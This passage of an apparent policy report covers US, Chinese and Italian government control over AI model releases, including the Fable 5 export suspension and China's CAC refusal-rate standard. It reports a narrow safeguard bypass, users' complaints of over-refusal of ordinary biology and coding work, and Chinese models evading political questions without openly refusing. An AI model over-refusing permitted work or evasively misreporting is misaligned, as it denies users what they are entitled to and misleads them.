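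The GSA's draft clause would affect the model itself more than the Pentagon's demand did. Anthropic could have accepted "all lawful uses" by deleting two lines from its usage policy, without changing how Claude behaved. The GSA draft would also require a vendor to ensure that its model did not refuse lawful requests because of company policy, which could mean further post-training or a separate government version. The vendor would have to judge which refusals reflect policy and which reflect the limits of what the model can do reliably, a distinction Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on. Companies that do not sell to the government can ignore such a clause, but they remain subject to other powers, such as the export-control directive the government used against Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026.

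## The Fable 5 suspension: the US government's hold over model releases

Anthropic publicly released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using it, and that evening Anthropic switched it off for every customer. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after tightening its safeguards and promising to work with the government on releases. Ten days before the Commerce directive, President Trump had signed an executive order that made government review of new models voluntary.

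### The release and the directive

In April Anthropic had given an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only to selected government and technology partners so that they could find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The June release came in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against hacking and some biological questions, while Mythos 5 was the same model with certain safeguards lifted for a limited group of customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class.

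Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations among those who spent thousands of hours in total testing the safeguards before launch. According to the Miami Herald, a person close to the company told reporters that the government had also approved the deployment. Anthropic's statement mentions the tests but no approval, so that claim rests on one unnamed source. If it is true, the company passed a voluntary review and could rely on the result for only three days.

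The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, and threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m.

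### Why an order about foreigners stopped the model for everyone

If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, American export law can treat that as an export to the person's own country, known as a deemed export. The directive therefore applied to a French engineer in California as much as to one in Paris, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify in real time which users were Americans. An IP address may show roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship.

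Many people also use a model without opening an account with its developer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes how businesses build models into internal tools, sales platforms and software agents, some of which adopt the newest model automatically. A foreign contractor might reach Fable 5 through any of them. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed its business customers to check their staff, and it had no time to arrange that. With a few weeks' notice, it might have kept some of those customers connected.

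The government could recall the model so quickly because Anthropic controlled access to it and had not published the weights. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. A public body abroad that had built a service on Fable 5 could therefore have switched to one of those models, but it would have had to test the replacement.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

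Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security inform a particular company, through an "is-informed" letter, that specific exports need a licence. Commerce sends these letters privately and has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to the legal site Just Security. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power before.

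The authority the department claimed does not explain why it acted. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials told the company orally that someone had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government did not publish the order, its reason or its legal basis, so Just Security had to infer the likely statute from press reports. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

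Anthropic accepted that the directive was binding but disputed the reasons for it. It had examined a report that it believed was the basis of the order. It said the reported method was narrow, that it knew of no harmful result, and that other public models could already do what Fable 5 had done in the demonstration. It added that no tester had found a method that defeated the safeguards broadly.

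The disagreement is about the standard a model has to meet. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with models already on sale and asked whether the reported method gave an attacker anything new. An official could reasonably apply a stricter standard and ask whether the safeguards could fail at all, since only they separated the public version from the restricted one. Anthropic conceded that they could, writing that no developer could yet make safeguards perfectly resistant and that someone would probably find a broad way around them eventually. It also argued that if a narrow weakness were enough to recall a model, the whole industry would have to stop releasing new ones. Commerce has not published the standard it applied, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was sensible or impossible to meet. Anthropic has an interest in the result of its comparison with rival models, but an independent laboratory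 with the report could check it.

### The terms of the return

Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to approved organisations listed in an annex to his letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as saying talks had made "significant progress". He had considered the risk that the models might be diverted to others and was now satisfied with the safeguards. On 30 June he wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 needed a licence any longer. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter.

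Anthropic made concessions on both the product and the release process. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic added guardrails that block some cybersecurity queries and pass them to the less capable Opus 4.8. According to the 26 June letter, Anthropic also committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Lutnick did not elaborate. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* likewise says the controls were lifted after a set of security commitments.

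After Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it refused basic questions in the biological sciences and restricted ordinary coding work. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8 and promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests. One company and one government department had settled what Fable 5 would refuse for users worldwide, and neither those users nor any other government that relied on the model took part in the talks.

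### Whether Anthropic could appeal

Anthropic had several ways to contest the directive, none of them attractive. It could have applied for licences, but licensing makes little sense for a mass-market product with foreign users everywhere. The export regulations also let companies appeal many of the bureau's decisions to the under secretary who heads it. The under secretary was Kessler, whose bureau administered the control and whose superior had sent the letter.

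Legal recourse was more limited than in the supply-chain case. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the powers Congress gave them.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog suggests how Anthropic might have made the second argument. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology to a foreign person, but people who use Fable 5 receive its answers and never see the model itself. Commerce could have tried to control particular answers, which users do receive, but the letter required a licence for the models. Access to answers that the model has yet to produce is only potential, and the bureau itself has said that potential access is not a release. The essay also considers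 another route, in which Commerce would have added the models to its published list of controlled items. The release argument looks serious, though judges often give the executive latitude on national security, as the Washington appeals court later did with the supply-chain designation.

Anthropic appears to have used none of these routes. It called the directive a misunderstanding, complied and negotiated. Negotiating was probably quicker, since it brought Fable 5 back in nineteen days, while Anthropic's supply-chain suit in California took more than five months to reach a final judgment. As a result, no court has decided whether Commerce can use export law in this way, and the department remains free to try it again.

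Congress asked questions about the controls, but asking could not lift them. House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that he appeared to have applied export powers in a significant new way, with consequences well beyond a single model (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

### Executive Order 14409

The directive is hard to reconcile with the policy that Trump had announced on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mostly with cyber defence. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order's third section sets up pre-release review, in which a government body tests a model before the public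 can use it.

| | Review under Executive Order 14409 | Directive of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A developer that chooses to take part | The Commerce Department |
| Models covered | Those the director of the National Security Agency designates after classified tests of cyber capability | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by name |
| Timing | Access for up to 30 days before a developer releases the model to other trusted partners | Three days after public release |
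| Power to stop a model | None | Licence requirement for every foreign national |
| Penalty for ignoring it | None | Criminal and civil penalties |

Section 3(c) of the order bars officials from treating the review as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That limit applies only to what officials do under that section. The government could still block a model using other laws, because section 5(a) preserves every power that a department already has under them, and Commerce relied on one of those powers. The directive therefore contradicted the spirit of the order without breaching its terms. Anthropic could not have enforced the order in any case, because under section 5(c) it creates no rights against the government.

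The order also gives officials some influence over who gets early access to a model. Developers who join the scheme are to work with the government to select these "trusted partners". The order does not specify how the two sides choose or what happens if they disagree.

### The argument that this is licensing

The government also influenced a release by OpenAI, whose models the directive did not cover. At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June it launched the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the partners as vetted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch bad news and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. The request makes it harder to explain the directive as a quarrel between one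 company and an administration that already disliked it. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats the request as evidence that Washington was applying a new policy to the whole industry.

On 8 July news came that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, treats that report as confirmation that the government now approves releases. Its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. In its account, a company that has watched Commerce pull a rival's model will treat a request as an order. The article offers no direct evidence of why OpenAI agreed. OpenAI may have shared the security concern or wanted good relations with a large customer.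 Still, the request came within two weeks of the directive.

The White House denies that it approves releases, and formally it is right. An American developer can publish a model without asking anyone, and the government has to act if it wants to stop the model. In China, by contrast, a company needs state approval before it offers a chatbot to the public. Calling the American system "licensing" therefore overstates the government's routine control, and may understate the uncertainty developers face. A licence usually protects its holder once granted, but Anthropic had nothing comparable to show Commerce on 12 June.

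The administration's handling of the voluntary framework made these suspicions worse. On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework by its deadline, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Only a select group of companies would know the details, Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that this left other companies, researchers and American allies guessing how the government meant to carry out the policy.

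By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A large company that has read the rules can prepare for them, while a small one may learn of a requirement only after it has trained its model. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. The unknowns listed by Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, include which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

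### For and against official discretion

A government that learns of a dangerous flaw may have only hours to respond. The Commerce Department got Fable 5 offline in an evening. A hearing with notice, evidence and a reply would have left the model available for days or weeks, and if the danger had been real, attackers could have used that time. Secrecy also has a purpose, because publishing the reason for a recall may teach people how to defeat the safeguards, and developers and hostile states can learn from a published test of hacking ability what the government can and cannot detect. Models also change so quickly that a threshold written into law might be out of date within a year.

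Not all critics reject the power itself. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only under a statute and through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It worries that outsiders cannot tell whether such actions are legitimate. In its hypothetical examples, officials give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other, or hold back one company's release while approving that of a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

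DeepLearning.AI doubts that governments should intervene in releases, because large companies may capture the process until only a few models get through. If governments do intervene, it wants stable and predictable rules. The article discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder sits on Amazon's board, so DeepLearning.AI is not a neutral observer.

The need for speed justifies suspending a model before explaining why, but it is a poor reason for never explaining. Commerce could have suspended the model on the Friday and given Anthropic written reasons the following week. It could have published the standard that a model must meet while keeping the technical details confidential. Judges can examine secret evidence in private. The Center for American Progress proposes a similar approach that combines a temporary power to restrict a model with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible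 override by Congress. The drawbacks are that officials would have to defend close decisions and a court might put a dangerous model back on sale.

Congress is now more likely to take this up. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections and have promised to investigate AI companies and the administration's dealings with them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand safety incident reporting and may advance it without her Republican co-author. They also report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have explicit authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

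### Britain's early access

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models for dangerous capabilities. It depends on developers for access before release and had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. The directive of 12 June made no distinction between allies and adversaries, so as worded it required a licence for a British civil servant as well as for a Chinese engineer. Axios reported that the withdrawal had created uncertainty among allies and weakened the cyber capabilities of those that had been using the models.

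In autumn 2026 the institute lost its early access to US models and later regained it. One of Conner's open questions about the framework is whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. While the framework's text is secret, British officials outside the arrangement cannot check what a developer may send them or under what conditions they might lose access again.

The episode shows how little control a foreign reviewer has. Britain's institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees and Washington tolerates it. It could not have appealed against the American decision, and its findings could not have kept Fable 5 available to British users. Britain could still test models after general release, but the results would be less useful because the public would already have the models. DeepLearning.AI expects that governments which see Washington restrict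 top models will want to develop their own or buy from less restrictive partners. Few countries can develop a model at the level of Fable 5, and those that buy would still depend on a supplier.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement under which each company is to monitor its own models, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of its board check the work.

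The June directive arose from Commerce's worry about what people might do with Fable 5. The accord is instead mainly about whether companies can control their models, for example by preventing them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. It does not change Commerce's export powers.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. The auditor works for the company it audits, as do the accountants who audit a listed company's books, but securities law requires the listed company to hire them and publish their opinion. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to turn the accord's commitments into binding regulation. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force. The appointment gave Clayton responsibility for the accord but did not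 make it legally binding.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on deadlines with them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The White House announced no penalty for missing these deadlines.

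## China: state approval before a chatbot reaches the public

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China must first get approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. A provincial office examines the model, then the central office does, and either can withhold approval. Hundreds of services have passed, but the CAC does not publish how many have failed. A company that fails usually adjusts its model and tries again.

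### What the 2023 rules cover

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the rules in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives an English translation. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public.

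Article 4 requires services to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It bans content that incites terrorism or ethnic hatred, which many countries also prohibit. It also bans content that undermines "social stability" or harms the nation's image, and the Measures do not define either phrase.

The approval system rests on Article 17, which applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning those that could influence what people think or help them to organise. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. An earlier draft would have required an assessment of every public service, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final wording is narrower, but officials still generally applied the stricter procedure to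 every public chatbot and image generator, and perhaps to some products meant only for business customers. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, bases this account on interviews in 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process.

If a provider breaks the rules, regulators can order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Under Article 20, the CAC can ask other authorities to take technical measures against services from abroad. Private companies also enforce the licensing rules. On 31 July 2023, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, a law firm's note on the filing requirements (解 and 赵, 2023). The store told their developers that they lacked the necessary Chinese licences. It acted two weeks before the Measures took effect, relying on earlier rules about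 synthetic content.

### From application to filing number

Chinese officials use three procedures with similar names.

| Procedure | Which services | What the company submits |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Those whose algorithms could influence opinion or mobilise people, including recommendation feeds | A form and a self-assessment, within ten working days of launch |
| Large-model filing | Chatbots and other generative services for the public | Documents, a security assessment and test accounts, before launch |
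| Registration | Public services built on a model that someone has already filed | Documents and test accounts, without a security assessment report |

Algorithm filing is largely a formality, according to Bit Wise's sources. Large-model filing is much harder, and the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes its six steps. The company gets a form from its provincial CAC office, prepares the documents, assesses the model itself and submits everything with test accounts. The provincial office then checks the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model based on the office's feedback and submits again. If it passes, the central CAC reviews the documents and the technology again, then either issues a filing number or makes the company begin a new filing.

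The documents include a list of blocked keywords, the test questions and the rules that staff followed when labelling training data. The company must also supply test accounts, some with its extra content filters and some without. An unfiltered account shows officials how the model itself answers, so a developer probably cannot rely on filters alone and has to shape the answers in post-training.

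Practice varies. Some of Bit Wise's sources described provincial offices that ran their own tests, while others described offices that only forwarded documents to Beijing. Some lawyers believed the CAC had outsourced the testing.

Scholars disagree about whether this is a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, says lawyers have observed that many firms merely register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators made registration more like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Sheehan's description better fits the Guangzhou procedure for a new public chatbot, since a company gets no number until both offices approve, while Zhang's fits an app built on a model that has already passed.

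### The tests in the national standard

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets out the tests a model should be able to pass. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on TC260-003, a technical document the same standards committee published in February 2024. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the organisations that drafted the standard, which include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but no users' organisation.

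The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as inciting subversion or harming the national image. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

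Some requirements apply before training. A developer may not use a data source if more than 5 per cent of the sampled material is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, at least 96 per cent of items must be acceptable in a manual check of at least 4,000, and at least 98 per cent must be acceptable in a software check of at least a tenth of the data.

The developer then needs three banks of questions to test the model's answers. The first has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, the second has at least 500 that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer. The third must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health, so a general chatbot cannot pass by refusing to discuss China at all.

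In the example below, the pass marks come from the standard and the two versions of the model are hypothetical.

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, checked by people | 1,000 | At least 900 | 930 | 925 |
| Answers free of all 31 risks, checked by software | 1,000 | At least 900 | 941 | 938 |
| Prompts the model should refuse | 300 | At least 285 refused | 291 | 279 |
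| Prompts the model should answer | 300 | At most 15 refused | 24 | 12 |

Version 1 fails because it refuses 8 per cent of the prompts it should answer, above the 5 per cent limit. The developer makes it less cautious. Version 2 refuses only 4 per cent of those prompts, but it refuses 93 per cent of the prompts it should refuse, below the required 95 per cent. It fails too, because a model must meet every threshold. The developer has to train the model to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, which is harder than making it stricter or laxer overall.

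Chance also affects whether a model near the threshold passes. A model that refuses exactly 95 per cent of all the prompts it should refuse has only slightly better than an even chance of passing on a random sample of 300 of them.

The standard's numbers are less exact than they look, because someone must still judge whether an answer harms the national image. The developer also writes its own question banks, so it could choose easy questions. Officials run their own tests as a check, but the questions they use have not been published. CSET also doubts how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given the intense competition among Chinese developers. Even so, a Chinese developer can read the pass marks before it trains a model, while most American developers cannot read the White House's review framework, which is unpublished.

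### Filings, delays and rejections

The number of approved services has grown quickly. According to Bit Wise, 190 models had completed the filing by August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports a total of 748 by the end of 2025, including 446 added that year, and says local regulators had registered 435 applications built on filed models. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 48 filings and 46 registrations for January and February 2026. A later Digital Policy Alert notice adds 72 and 49 for March and April, bringing the totals to 868 filed services and 530 registered applications.

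These totals do not give a pass rate, because the government publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models, of which about 45 per cent had filed successfully. The rest had not necessarily failed, because academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

The approval process typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. A developer's competitors may release a better model in that time. Bit Wise suggests that some companies might launch abroad first or focus on business customers.

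The registry shows little about how a service changes after it receives its number. ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share a single entry. Under the standard, developers should repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. Because this assessment is internal, the CAC gets no new chance to refuse, so its veto is strongest before the first launch.

The CAC can still act against a service that is already running. In July 2026 it announced the results of the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the CAC had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. The campaign affected far more products than the registry contains.

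### How Chinese models answer political questions

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), one of several studies of how Chinese models handle politics, compared refusals across languages and political figures. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese politicians than about politicians from other regions. But refusals are an uncertain sign of censorship, because the study sometimes counted an answer as a refusal when the model did not know who the politician was. The Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek also refused most often in Arabic, while the American models Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese.

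A model can also answer a question and still follow the official line. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read four models' Chinese-language answers to the same 32 politically sensitive prompts. They found Communist Party propaganda framing in 30 of Qwen's answers (94 per cent) and 25 of DeepSeek's (78 per cent). DeepSeek also made factual errors in 11 answers (34 per cent). These percentages are rough estimates because each model gave only 32 answers.

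In the study, GLM-Z1, another Chinese model, gave detailed and historically accurate answers to all 32 prompts in English, including provocative questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. In Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, even though its English answers showed that it had learned the facts.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found a similar difference when it tested four Chinese models on requests that varied in their political subject and in how much they could help people act together. In Chinese, 23 per cent of answers to political requests avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2 per cent in English. Counting only refusals would miss most of this difference. Refusals depended partly on whether a request involved coordinating people, a concern also found in Article 17's phrase about social mobilisation, though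 some refusals went beyond that concern.

These results are what one would expect from a developer trying to pass the standard's tests. If a model may refuse only 5 per cent of ordinary questions about China but must keep prohibited content out of 90 per cent of its answers, the safest response is often an evasive or officially approved one. But the tests may not have caused the behaviour, since Chinese training data may already reflect censorship and companies were cautious about political content long before they built chatbots. Comparing the same model before and after its filing would provide better evidence.

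The standard alone also does not easily explain the difference between languages, because it requires question banks in every language a service supports. Developers or officials may pay more attention to Chinese because most of the service's users speak it.

### What a developer can do after failing

The usual remedy for a company that does not pass is to adjust its model and resubmit. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to "fail", because companies can try again. Some may repeat the process for a long time. Resubmission is also a form of negotiation, since the provincial office tells the company what to change, but a company that needs the Chinese market has little to bargain with.

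Under Chinese administrative law, a company can also apply for administrative reconsideration, in which a government body reviews an official decision, or sue the agency. Both remedies are easier to use against a definite refusal. If officials keep asking a company for changes, it may never receive one, and the Interim Measures set no deadline for the CAC to decide. Anthropic at least had a written order it could have challenged when it negotiated over Fable 5.

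The Guangzhou guide does not mention reconsideration or lawsuits. Bit Wise's lawyers describe repeated rounds of fine-tuning and testing but mention no company that sought reconsideration or sued. Developers have a practical reason to avoid a public dispute, since the CAC appears to stay in contact with a service after its launch. A company that won in court would still have to work with the regulator it had sued.

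### What users can do

Users can complain to the company or to the government. Article 15 of the Measures requires providers to offer an easy way to complain, publish their procedure and time limits, and report the outcome. Article 18 gives users the right to report a service to the authorities if it breaks the rules. The national standard also requires providers to have monitoring staff, whose work includes analysing complaints from outside.

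These channels work better for a user who finds a defamatory or discriminatory answer, and can point to a specific prohibition, than for one who thinks a chatbot is evading a question about history. The Measures call for accurate and reliable content, and the standard allows models to refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite prohibited content. But the company or a regulator judges the complaint, and both have reasons to prefer a cautious answer. Neither document provides for an independent reviewer.

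Users have more direct control over their own data. They can ask a provider to correct or delete their personal information, and the standard requires providers to give them a convenient way to opt out of having what they type used for training, which it suggests should take no more than four clicks to reach. Providers must also warn users that their service may be suspended if they repeatedly enter prohibited content.

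### The withdrawal of AI companions in July 2026

Companies may withdraw a feature before a regulator orders them to. The Cyberspace Administration of China's rules on human-like AI services, issued in April 2026, took effect on 15 July. Providers must warn users about excessive use and intervene when they detect signs of addiction. The rules ban content that provokes extreme emotions in minors or encourages a dependence that damages real relationships, and they forbid training models on sensitive conversations.

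*Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported on 5 July that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were about to disable customised agents. Doubao, which had more than 300 million monthly users, set 15 July as the date. According to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*, Qwen planned to remove its human-like agents on 10 July, and Tencent's Yuanbao had withdrawn a similar feature in June.

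Published summaries of the rules describe limits on AI companions, not a general ban. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* notes that Doubao directed its users to a separate companion app. ByteDance may have found it easier to confine the regulated feature to one product than to supervise it inside China's most popular chatbot. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), in the state-owned Global Times, reports that Doubao attributed the change to "product adjustment". An industry observer told the newspaper that compliance and the feature's limited commercial prospects could both have played a part.

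Some users objected on the social network Weibo because they had formed long relationships with their companions. Users had no power to keep the feature running, but Doubao gave them until 15 October to view and export their conversations before it deleted the data.

### The official rationale and its critics

The Measures list several aims, including national security, the public interest, citizens' rights and the healthy development of AI. Under Article 3, officials must give equal weight to development and security. Some evidence supports the government's claim to balance the two. The government narrowed the 2023 draft, exempted research and internal use, and let companies help write the standard. The restrictions on companion services also respond to a danger that has led to lawsuits against developers in the United States.

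Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* infers that the government's top priority is to retain control of information, because providers face lighter duties before launch for other risks. The standard partly supports this reading. It requires at least 200 blocked keywords for each risk in the political group and 100 for each form of discrimination, but sets no minimum for violations of privacy or other personal rights. However, the political group also includes terrorism, violence and pornography, so not all of its keywords are meant to protect the government from criticism.

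Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) objects that political requirements are becoming part of the design and operation of AI systems, extending censorship beyond media and online platforms. This kind of censorship can be hard to notice because a fluent answer that leaves out an event, unlike a deleted web page, gives no sign that something is missing.

Officials have been more willing to discuss the burden on companies. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce compliance costs. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling with the number of filings and was considering limiting full tests to higher-risk models. This would shorten the wait for many developers, but a widely used political chatbot would be unlikely to qualify for the lighter procedure.

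## Regulators that take a system off the market: ChatGPT, Grok and the EU procedure

China's regulator has the most power over a chatbot before its launch, but regulators elsewhere have acted against services already running. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority issued an order that kept ChatGPT out of the country for four weeks. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The service returned in each country after the company made or promised changes, though in Italy a fine and a court case followed. The European Union's AI Act now has a formal procedure for such disputes. A national authority can restrict a system and the European Commission can overrule it, but many of the duties this procedure would enforce do not apply until December 2027 or later.

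### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach at ChatGPT affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Article 58 lets an authority limit a company's use of personal data while it investigates.

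*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four findings behind the order. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

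The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. The Garante's president issued it alone as an urgent measure, and the full board ratified it on 8 April. Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*, an unofficial machine translation, shows that disobeying the order carried a criminal penalty as well as fines, and that OpenAI could appeal to an Italian court. OpenAI blocked Italian users itself and offered to cooperate. Its managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April, and the company then asked the Garante to lift the order.

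The Garante set its terms six days after the meeting. Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) contains nine demands, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. It had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training
- let people object to that use, even if they had never used ChatGPT
- let people correct false information about themselves, or have their data erased if correction was technically impossible
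- show users the privacy notice before they signed up
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead
- give users an easy way to keep their own data out of training, if it chose legitimate interest
- ask users their age before letting them back in

The other two had separate deadlines. By 15 May OpenAI had to run a publicity campaign in the Italian media about the use of people's data. By 31 May it had to submit a plan for age checks that would exclude children under 13, and older minors without a parent's consent.

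ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy, added opt-out forms and given people a way to have inaccurate information erased. It applied these changes across Europe. Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) quotes the company saying it had "addressed or clarified" the issues. ANSA (2023) reported that, according to the Garante, some of the new information was also available to people outside Europe. The Garante had therefore obtained changes for people outside Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT.

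### The fine and the Court of Rome

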